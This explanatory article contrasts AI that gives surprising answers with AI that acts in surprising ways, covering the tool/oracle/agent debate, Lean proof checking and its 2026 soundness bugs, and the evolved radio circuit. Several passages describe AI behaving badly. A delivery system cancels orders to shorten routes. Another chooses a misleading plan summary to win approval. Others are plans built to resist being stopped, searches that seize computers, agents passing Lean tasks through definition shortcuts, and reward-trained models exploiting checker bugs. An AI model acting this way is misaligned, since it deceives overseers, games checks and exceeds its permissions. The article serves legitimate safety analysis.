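# Novel answers and novel means: AI that finds surprising results and AI that acts in surprising ways

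## What separates a novel answer from a novel means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can surprise their users in two ways. A system can produce a result nobody expected, such as a proof or a design. If it can change things in its surroundings as well as answer, it can also carry out a task in a way nobody expected. Writers on AI safety have argued for well over a decade about whether a machine limited to answering would be safer, and whether anyone could keep it to that limit.

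A delivery firm, for example, wants shorter routes and gives the job to a system that has the addresses and a road map. The system prints a route nobody at the firm had thought of, in which the vans serve the far bank of the river first and cross back once instead of four times. The firm then gives the same job to a second system, which also has access to the customer accounts. This system shortens the routes, as the firm asked, by canceling the distant orders.

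The printed route is a *novel answer*, an output that arrives through its intended channel but whose content the people who set the task did not foresee. The cancellation is a *novel means*, a path from a system's operations to its goal that runs through its surroundings and that those people did not foresee.

"Unforeseen" here means unforeseen by the people who set the task. A retired driver may have known the river trick for years, and any accountant could have guessed that dropping customers shortens a route. The manager's expectations matter because she chose her checks based on them. She expected a list of stops and planned to read it before a van moved, so an odd list takes up a few minutes of her time. She did not expect the task to involve the accounts, so she probably hears about the cancellations from the customers. Being unforeseen doesn't make something good or bad, since a novel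 answer can be wrong and a novel means can be harmless or even welcome.

### Where the terms come from

The best-known version of the contrast between showing and doing comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he described a "tool" as a program that calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route. He described an "agent" as a program that makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

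In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced systems into four classes, which Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool differs from the other three mainly in lacking a goal that directs its behaviour.

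Usage of the term "oracle" varies. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats oracles as a type of genie built only to answer questions. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting cases. In that sense, an oracle, or answer-only system, is a system whose only intended effect on the world is its answer to a question. An agent chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out itself.

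Even when clearly defined, these names conflate where a system's output goes with how the system chose it. Grace notes that Bostrom's oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or a rational agent that can act only by answering, so the word "oracle" leaves open how the system chose its output. Karnofsky recognized this and insisted that his tool was neither an agent locked in a box nor an agent carefully built to want to answer well. The word "tool", however, leaves open where the output goes. Grace imagines an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers and produces popular science books without anyone directing it, and without pushing for any particular result. She proposes to place systems by how goal-directed they are and how much say people keep in what they do. Two somewhat narrower questions serve a similar purpose and are easier to apply to a particular case.

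### Who carries out the output, and how the system picked it

One difference is whether people or the system carry out the output. In an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky described his tool in a few lines of pseudocode. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function. It then predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action in turn, keeping the action with the highest score so far. The last line reports that action. Changing "report" to "execute" makes the program an agent, even though the rest of the code stays the same.

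Tallinn objected that almost anyone could make the replacement from outside. A trivial "master" program could query the predictor over and over and act on each reply. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably easy, though he doubted that a program able only to send packets of data could accomplish as much as a well-funded person. Either way, who carries out the output depends far more on a system's permissions and connections than on its intelligence. Some arrangements fall in between. Bostrom allowed for genies and sovereigns that describe what they will do before doing it, but a manager who approves every description without reading it makes the decision in name only.

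By what standard did the system pick this output over the others it could have given? One possibility is selection by content:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y V(y)$$

Here $y$ is a possible output, and $V(y)$ is its score on a check. The expression "arg max" means "the $y$ for which the following quantity is largest", and the star marks the output the system actually gives. For a mathematical proof, $V$ could be 1 if a checking program accepts every step and 0 otherwise. For the delivery firm, $V$ could be the negative of the route's length on a stored map, so that shorter routes score higher.

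The check must be fixed, meaning that its result depends only on the output and nothing in the output can change the check. A proof-checking program comes close to this ideal, but a manager who grades routes by eye falls short because a well-phrased description can raise a route's grade without any change to the route.

The other possibility is selection by effects:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(\text{world}) \mid do(y)]$$

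$U(\text{world})$ is a number that grades a state of the world, for instance by how many kilometres the firm's vans drive this month. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The vertical bar means "given that". The notation $do(y)$ comes from the study of causes and means that $y is brought about rather than merely observed. For example, short delivery routes tend to occur on days with few orders, so seeing that today's route is short is some evidence of slow trade, but shortening the route by reordering the stops doesn't affect trade. A system that selects by effects is choosing what to bring about, so it needs to know what bringing $y$ about would cause, not just what tends to occur alongside $y$.

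Both formulas are idealisations, because real programs seldom check every possible output. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, notes that even route planners often settle for a good path over the best one. On hard problems, the result depends on both the score and which answers the search finds easily, so "arg max" is best read as "the highest-scoring output that the search found".

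A definition from causal modelling helps to tell the two standards apart in practice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose the firm changes its software so that a cancelled order stays on the van's list. A system that had been cancelling orders to shorten routes would stop once it had data on the change. A program that searches for proofs would produce the same proofs whether they were published or thrown away.

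The two questions give four combinations:

| | Selection by content | Selection by effects |
|---|---|---|
| **People carry out the output** | A proof that has passed a checker | A plan handed to people |
| **The system carries out the output** | An experiment whose only purpose is to learn something | An agent pursuing an outcome |

A proof can be checked without considering how it will be used, which is up to the mathematician who receives it. But the merit of a plan depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. Karnofsky's tool produces plans, since it scores actions by their predicted outcomes and displays the results without acting on them. The system that cancelled the orders carried out the action itself, so it goes in the bottom right.

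The experiment is the least secure of the four. Suppose the software in a closed-loop laboratory instructs a robot to mix two compounds because two rival theories disagree most about that mixture. Although the robot acts, this is selection by content, because the score comes from the design of the experiment and a fixed statistical model. It would be the same whether the mixture turned out to be a medicine or a solvent. If the designers instead reward the measured fall in uncertainty after each run, anything that lowers the measured figure scores well, including a miscalibrated instrument, and the robot belongs one column to the right.

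### Why "it only produces text" does not settle the matter

People often describe a system as safe, or at least as safer, because it only produces text. The description leaves both questions open.

Text can be an action. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) observed that the most efficient plan a very capable system could offer would probably be a sequence of commands to type. A person who types them is carrying out the output in a thin sense, but if the text goes straight to a program that runs it, the system is carrying it out. Tallinn's example of a master program asks the oracle, whose replies would be strings of characters, for the best packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

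How the system picked its text is harder to see from outside. Karnofsky's pseudocode contains a function that predicts the outcome of an action, and a commenter in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked which event that prediction starts from. The function could predict what happens if people implement the action, or what happens if the computation outputs it, including how people react to reading it. Either way, the system selects by predicted effects.

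An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose the delivery system can print one of four texts, and the manager may adopt the plan or ignore it.

| Text | Kilometres saved if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected saving from printing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar-looking plan | 120 | 0.90 | 108 |
| A strange-looking plan | 200 | 0.30 | 60 |
| A plan that cuts drivers' breaks, with the cut stated | 160 | 0.20 | 32 |
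| The same plan, with the cut left out | 160 | 0.95 | 152 |

A system that scores plans on the assumption that people follow them prints the strange-looking plan, which scores 200. Under this scoring, the honest and misleading descriptions of the third plan tie at 160, so the system gains nothing by hiding anything. A system that scores the act of printing chooses the misleading description, which scores 152, even though nobody programmed it to deceive. Reaching the goal now depends on how the manager reacts, and the misleading summary is a novel means because it works by influencing her.

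Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the same reasoning further. An agent could start on a plan that people would hate, but a text-only system would achieve nothing by proposing a plan that people would abandon halfway, so it would propose plans that people will not want to stop, at least until it is too late. He concluded that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent. A commenter on his post replied that a tool in Karnofsky's sense does not try to get its plan adopted and only reports which plans score highest. Each description seems right for a different kind of system. Armstrong's conclusion follows if the system scores the effects of printing a plan, and Karnofsky's confidence is reasonable if it scores only the plan itself.

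It is hard to keep a system's score from depending on the reader, because the system also has to explain its plans. In Yudkowsky's example, the full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a certain pawn move is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. To explain its plans, a system would have to model the user, predict how much each possible explanation would improve the accuracy of the user's beliefs, and choose on that basis. The system would then be optimising its effect on the user's mind, even though the designers wanted only clarity. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists explaining things to programmers without putting them "inside an argmax" as an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient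 despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

The problem arises even with plain forecasts, which involve no plan. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle scored on its accuracy may choose a phrasing that turns its answer into a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a published warning that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual" oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. A subsystem occasionally hides the answer from users, and the design scores the oracle only on those occasions, so that it always gives the forecast that would be most accurate if unread. Ordinary and counterfactual oracles differ in how they are scored, though users of both see the same thing, a sentence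 on a screen.

A system searching for an answer can also act on its surroundings before it produces any text. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, which predates Karnofsky's essay, Yudkowsky argued that answering hard questions takes very powerful optimisation, whatever people call it. In 2011, Tallinn worried that an oracle might turn the planet into computing hardware to find or test its answer. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as given, apart perhaps from a few safe ways of fetching more, and can recommend that its users collect further data without collecting it itself. That reply is sound if the system's affordances, the actions that its tools and permissions make available, are in fact limited in this way. Selecting outputs by their content does not guarantee that limit, because the check $V$ determines which output is chosen, not what the system does while searching. A program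 that searches for proofs and has a network connection could take over other people's machines to speed up the search, and the proof checker would still accept the result.

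## Mathematical proof that a machine can check

Formal mathematics is the clearest case of AI that is surprising only in its answers. A mathematician states a theorem in a language that a computer can parse, an AI model writes a proof in the same language, and a small program called a *kernel* checks the proof step by step. The proof may be millions of lines long and take an approach that no mathematician would have chosen, but if the kernel works properly and accepts it, the theorem follows from the axioms.

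Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Coq, Isabelle and Mizar can also check proofs, but none has become as widely used, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's users have built Mathlib, a shared library of checked definitions and theorems that new proofs can cite.

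### From a theorem to a checked proof

Somebody first has to translate the theorem into a *formal statement*, a theorem written in a language that the kernel can read. "There are infinitely many primes" could become "for every natural number $n$ there is a prime $p$ with $p \ge n$", which refers only to individual numbers and avoids the idea of infinity. Each term needs a formal definition, which the translator takes from Mathlib or writes from scratch.

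One of the smallest possible examples comes from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The theorem is named `one_plus_one`, and its formal statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof comes last, and here it is the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a piece of data of that type. It therefore checks a proof much as an ordinary compiler checks that a variable declared as a whole number holds one.

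To check the claim, the kernel unfolds the definitions. The natural numbers start from 0, and every later number is the successor $S$ of the one before, so 1 is $S(0)$ and 2 is $S(S(0))$. Addition has two rules, $m + 0 = m$ and $m + S(n) = S(m + n)$. Applying the second rule and then the first gives

$$1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2$$

If someone changes the 2 in the statement to a 3, the two sides unfold to different numbers and the kernel rejects the proof. (For large numbers the real kernel uses faster arithmetic, but the principle is the same.)

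Lean also accepts unfinished proofs. An author can write `sorry` where the proof should go and come back to it later, as Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025) shows with an even smaller theorem, 2 = 2. A file that compiles may therefore still contain gaps. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the file must compile and contain no `sorry`, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem must contain only the standard ones. Checking the axioms matters because an author can assume almost anything by declaring it an axiom. In advice on a Lean forum about judging AI-written proofs, Jason Rute (2025) reckoned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, but allowed for axioms that isolate an important earlier result too hard to formalise.

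### How a model searches for a proof

In the simplest version of the search, the model writes a candidate proof, or only the next step, and Lean tries to compile it. If that fails, Lean returns an error message or a list of the goals that remain, which the model uses in its next attempt. The model can also split a hard theorem into smaller ones, leave a `sorry` in place of each proof, and fill in the proofs one at a time. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the process as a search for a path of correct intermediate statements that ends at the theorem, with the compiler as an "incorruptible referee".

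The same loop can train a model. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean and reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. AlphaProof earns a reward when Lean accepts its proof. It performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Some searches look for a mathematical object instead of a proof. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that construct the object. A scoring function grades each construction, and the system keeps a large pool of programs to improve on. FunSearch found larger cap sets (patterns of points in which no three lie on a line) than any previously known. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved on known results for several problems, including how many equal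 spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. A construction receives a grade, whereas a proof only passes or fails, but both are judged by their content and not by what anybody does with them.

People have often had to guide the search. For *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it wrote some 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on a sample will do on new data. Their first instructions for extending a known inequality from very smooth functions to a wider class mentioned a "Fatou-type argument", after a standard theorem about limits of integrals. Mathlib's version covers only functions that never drop below zero, and the function in question, $t \log t$, is negative between 0 and 1. Three versions of the instructions failed. The fourth included a trick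 for shifting the function upwards, and the agent finished the proof on its first attempt. Retrying with unchanged instructions almost never worked.

The agent in that project, which ran on a model from late 2025, proved only about 15% of the library's results on its own. Later systems have needed less help. Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, compares two ways of describing repetitive text. An earlier researcher had shown that one description could be larger than the other by a factor of at most about $n^{1/3}$ for a text of length $n$, and had asked whether that exponent was the best possible. The paper reports that the best possible exponent is 1/4. AI agents found the constructions and proofs, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work. Mayer chose the questions, read the main text, reviewed the proofs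 in the appendices, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

### Proofs without readers

Such a search does not favour arguments that people can follow. The Equational Theories Project, a large online collaboration, took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked for every ordered pair whether the first law implies the second. The laws concern *magmas*, which are sets with an operation $\diamond$ that combines any two elements into one, with no further rules assumed. One example is the commutative law, $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the participants had settled all 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions, with Lean checking the answers. People wrote a very small number of the proofs that one law implies another by hand, and relied on simple rewriting rules, the logical links between the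 laws, and automated theorem provers for the rest.

One of the laws is

$$x = (y \diamond x) \diamond ((x \diamond z) \diamond z)$$

This equation forces $x = y$ for every $x$ and $y$, so the only non-empty magma that satisfies it has a single element, though it looks as if many magmas might. When the project began, people had found proofs of this only with a computer's help. The participants later reworked one into a form people can read, but doing the same for the whole collection would be hopeless.

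Fermat's Last Theorem is a more extreme case. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, with a multi-year grant, to formalise its proof. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Claude completed the project in eleven days and produced about fourteen million lines of Lean. At fifty lines to a page, that would fill 280,000 pages. Mathematicians already had a proof of the theorem, but no person will read this version from start to finish.

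Readers can still rely on a proof like this because the program that checks it is separate from whatever produced it, a principle that LambdaClass calls the de Bruijn criterion. The kernel tests only whether the rules permit each step, whatever its purpose. In the notation used earlier, $V(y)$ is 1 for any valid proof, whether it is elegant or incomprehensible.

Some mathematicians and computer scientists deny that an unreadable text of this kind is a proof. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton apply that argument to AI in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They write that a Lean verdict transmits a single bit, verified or not verified, and that a student cannot extract a new technique from it. They seem right that this is a loss,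 since mathematicians often value a proof mainly for the methods it introduces. But the objection concerns what a proof is useful for, and the single bit is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a bound holds, perhaps because a piece of software depends on it.

### When the statement is wrong

The kernel compares a proof with the formal statement in the file. It has no access to what the author meant. A variation on the earlier example shows how far apart the two can be:

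```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h : n < n) : 1 + 1 = 3 :=
  absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

In words, for any natural number $n$ that is smaller than itself, 1 + 1 = 3. No number is smaller than itself, so the statement is true, and the kernel accepts it. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously* true. The problem is obvious in a theorem this short, but it is easy to miss among thousands of lines of definitions.

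Miller encountered a real case while directing an AI system to formalise a result about the motion of many particles. A "weak solution" of the equation has to satisfy an identity for every function in a certain class of test functions. A mistake in the definitions had shrunk this class and made a key statement vacuously true. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a case in the same field where the class contained only the zero function, which makes both sides of such an identity zero whatever the particles do. The file in Miller's project compiled without errors, and a person found the mistake by reading it.

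Zhang and colleagues found three false statements in their project, all of which had survived several rounds of review by the AI itself:

- One concerned covering numbers, where $N(\varepsilon)$ is how many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ it takes to cover a set. The statement needed a limit on the ratio $N(\varepsilon)/N(2\varepsilon)$, and its assumptions did not supply one.
- Another claimed that at least one of two conditions always holds, although for some values of the parameters neither does.
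- The last used a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve. That works if the curve only falls, but this one did not.

Zhang and colleagues call a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure they encountered, but in their three cases the agent never completed such a proof. It kept reporting `sorry` and suggesting larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed a counterexample. This is expected, because a kernel that works correctly cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Miller's kind of error is arguably worse, because the statement was true but not the intended one, so the proof went through and gave no reason for suspicion. Zhang and colleagues recommend having a person review every statement before any attempt to prove it, and rechecking the statement if a `sorry` persists.

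Such errors are common. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 group of research agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean's list of axioms exposes the placeholder but not the shortcut, because changing a definition alters what the theorem claims without changing the axioms.

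DeMillo and Lipton think this problem has no end. Their example is Euler's formula, $V - E + F = 2$, for a flat-faced solid with $V$ vertices, $E$ edges and $F$ faces. Euler had no way to exclude a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, or a cube with a hollow inside, for which it is 4. Mathematicians took about another century to settle on a definition that makes the formula true. DeMillo and Lipton expect the definitions in any really interesting theorem to go through the same cycle of counterexample and repair.

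Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that reading a statement and its definitions is much less work than reading the proof. People or agents can do it, and rechecking a random sample of their judgements would show how often each gets it wrong. This answer is convincing when a theorem uses Mathlib definitions that many others have already tested by using them in proofs. It is weaker when a project has to write its own definitions, as Miller's and Zhang's both did, because the reader then has to examine the new definitions as closely as a referee would.

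### When the checker is wrong

Like any program, a kernel can have bugs. The serious ones are *soundness bugs*, which let the kernel accept a proof of something false. One is enough to make any statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Several came to light in the summer of 2026. DeMillo and Lipton quote the mathematician Terence Tao, a prominent user of Lean, as calling that period the "summer of Lean soundness bugs".

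Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on July 22. It involved *metaprograms*, code in a Lean file that runs while Lean compiles the file, usually to construct parts of proofs automatically. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could make the kernel accept any theorem. The notes add that such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. For proofs that might be dishonest, they recommend a separate tool, Comparator, which the bug did not affect.

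The next bug was worse, as it worked even against Comparator. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid because it exploited a gap in how the kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

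Later releases fixed more faults. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three soundness issues that OpenAI reported after using AI to attack the kernel. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The fault was in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings of text.

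DeMillo and Lipton conclude from that summer's events that a mathematician who relies on a Lean proof must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath both. They warn that as more theorems come to depend on earlier ones, a single hidden flaw could invalidate a whole body of work, which they call a "Single Point of Collapse". They add that nanoda, an independently written checker, also failed on the Collatz file because it shared the kernel's blind spots.

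That last claim does not match the developers' account. According to the July 28 notes from Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. It had an unrelated one, which somebody else had already reported and nanoda's developers had recently fixed, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. A second checker gives no protection against a bug that both share, but if their bugs are unrelated, an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger both. Someone who sets out to deceive can still look for a bug in each.

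Defenders of machine checking point out that the kernel is small enough for people to audit. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* names two further remedies, rechecking proofs with an independent verifier and proving the kernel correct in another formal theory. Once the developers have fixed a bug, anyone can also run the old proofs through the new kernel, which takes only computer time. Errors in a published paper have no comparable remedy. DeMillo and Lipton are right that Lean's home page goes too far in promising "absolute correctness", but the faults of 2026 are better evidence that checkers need repeated attack and repair than that checking is futile.

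### What AI systems have proved so far

Scores on test problems rose quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best models solved fewer than 2% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath when the benchmark appeared in November 2024. In September 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 98% on a later, harder set. A February 2026 challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten questions that were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

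Results without a formal check have been much less reliable on open problems than those scores suggest. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a partly automated pass through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders examined 200 of them and found 63 correct. Only 13 were meaningful, and most of those repeated published work.

The best-known results of August and September 2026 came with Lean proofs. In August Anthropic announced progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. The best earlier theorem proved this for about 42% of them. At the request of a staff member with no mathematical training, a version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66%. It generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and a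 Lean formalisation followed. A separate proof by a different method has since reached the same figure, which is strong evidence that the result is correct.

On September 8 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents found the argument in 88 hours, and formalising it in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said that it "has apparently been settled". The proof doesn't cover the versions without an outside force, which most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September, mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report. Their remaining work included comparing the Lean statement with the claim in the text. The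 first two outside papers on the construction assumed it was correct.

OpenAI's October 6 release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts. The other 560 had no such check, so a reader has to treat them like any other long, unrefereed argument. OpenAI soon withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors. DeMillo and Lipton do not record how many of these Lean had verified, which would be the most useful figure to know. They also mention reports that hand-picked referees are now screening some of the papers, and they object because the referees know where each paper came from and what result the company expects.

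New results can be formalised quickly. When an AI system produced a much-discussed counterexample in May 2026, Buzzard first asked whether anyone had formalised it. Nobody had, but he writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that a company with its own AI system formalised it in about a week.

### What a checked proof leaves open about the search

A mathematician can accept a Lean proof from a system she doesn't trust. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, applies the same rules whether the proof came from a careful colleague, a random search or a model trained to deceive her. Once she has read the formal statement and has reason to trust the kernel, she can judge whether the theorem is true without considering how the proof was produced.

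The history may matter a great deal for other purposes. In their own experiments, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents scientific papers, software and computers, along with permission to obtain more and an instruction to keep working until stopped. Each of these is an affordance, and none of them leaves a trace in a finished proof. A proof also can't establish where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working towards the Navier–Stokes result with a colleague and two companies' AI systems, says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts, and the Lean file is consistent with both accounts.

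The output can sometimes interfere with its own check. A Lean file that contains a metaprogram can do this if the metaprogram runs alongside the kernel, as in the July 22 bug. Checking the bare proof in a separate process prevents this. The false proof in the Collatz file passed without such interference because of a gap in the kernel's own rules.

Training could make models more likely to exploit such gaps. If a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof, an exploit gets the same reward as a real proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes a bet between two people on whether a model will take advantage of this. The one who expects it argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all of the bugs it reported. A model would submit such an exploit through the intended channel,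 but the exploit would work through a fault in the surrounding software, which makes it a novel means as well.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* explains why a mathematical proof alone cannot guarantee that the searching system stays within its limits. The theorem would describe a mathematical model of the system, and it would apply to the real system only if the real system could do nothing that the model could not. That is a factual claim about particular computers, which somebody has to establish by examining their tools, permissions and network connections.

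## Answers that contain plans, programs or designs

A proof needs no further action once a mathematician has accepted it, but people ask for circuits, programs and plans so that they can build, run or follow them. What happens then depends on the surroundings as well as on the answer. An answer can therefore contain a means that nobody foresaw, even when the system that produced it can only give answers.

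In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two problems that could arise when very capable software searches for something that meets a user's criterion. First, the solution may meet the criterion in a way that the user never intended and would have refused. Second, sophisticated software might plan its own search, deciding what data to gather and how to use its computers, and the plan that scores best might begin by acquiring more computers and stopping anyone who could interrupt. A proof checker guards against only the first problem, and a search for a design or plan can run into both.

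### An oscillator that was really a radio

One of Bostrom's examples of an unintended solution comes from an experiment in evolving circuits, which involved no agent or language model. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor and a resistor. Layzell wanted to do without capacitors, because large ones are hard to fit on a chip. He supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination.

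A genetic algorithm chose the switch settings. It set the switches according to a list, measured what came out of the resulting circuit, and gave the list a score. It then recombined the high-scoring lists into new ones and repeated the process. The score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz} \\[1ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

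Here $a$ is the average strength of the output and $f$ is its average frequency, over 20 samples spread across 2 milliseconds. The target frequency was 25 kHz. The fraction $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ is the lowest frequency in the sample divided by the highest, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and the constant $k$ scales the second term so that its maximum is 3. The 60 Hz limit prevents the 50 Hz hum of the British mains from counting towards a circuit's score.

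In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search made no progress because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore added the term $a$, which gives some credit for any output, even noise, so that the search had something to improve on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial. The signals only had to hold steady for 2 milliseconds. For example, a hypothetical signal that wandered between 23 and 25 kHz during the sample and averaged 24 kHz would earn $3 \times \frac{23}{25} \times \frac{24}{25} \approx 2.65$ out of 3 for its frequency.

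The genetic algorithm selected circuits by measuring their effects rather than predicting them. The score came from the output voltage in that room on that day, so anything in the room that influenced the voltage could raise a circuit's score. The algorithm worked without a model of radio or of the room. Anyone could have inspected the switch settings it returned, but the settings don't show that the circuit depended on the computers.

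Even the successful oscillators depended on their particular components and surroundings. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed when he disconnected it.

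Testing the circuits in a simulation would have ruled out the radio, since Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the influences its programmer thought to include. It would also have rejected good designs. When they simulated a circuit that worked on the board, the simulated version did not oscillate, even though they had included all the stray capacitance they expected.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the radio story among 26 cases of surprising behaviour in machine learning. They conclude that an optimiser in the real world can exploit anything that can influence its objective, including wiring, stray signals and people. They picked the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens. Layzell's experiment is a useful corrective because the same scoring rule that rewarded radios also produced ten oscillators,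 about half of its results.

### Programs that a computer scores by running them

Two systems from 2025 kept the basic loop of Layzell's experiment but replaced random recombination with a language model that rewrites code. In one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. Gemini models propose the edits, and the system runs quick tests on each new program before ones that need more computation.

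AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) that needs 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies pairs of entries 64 times, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's scheme by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of the product, so this is selection by content. DeepMind reported that, on more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it in about a fifth of cases.

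AlphaEvolve also worked on Google's own software. It wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that DeepMind says recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also sped up a routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. Somebody has to run and time the code to confirm gains like these, because a proof can't establish them.

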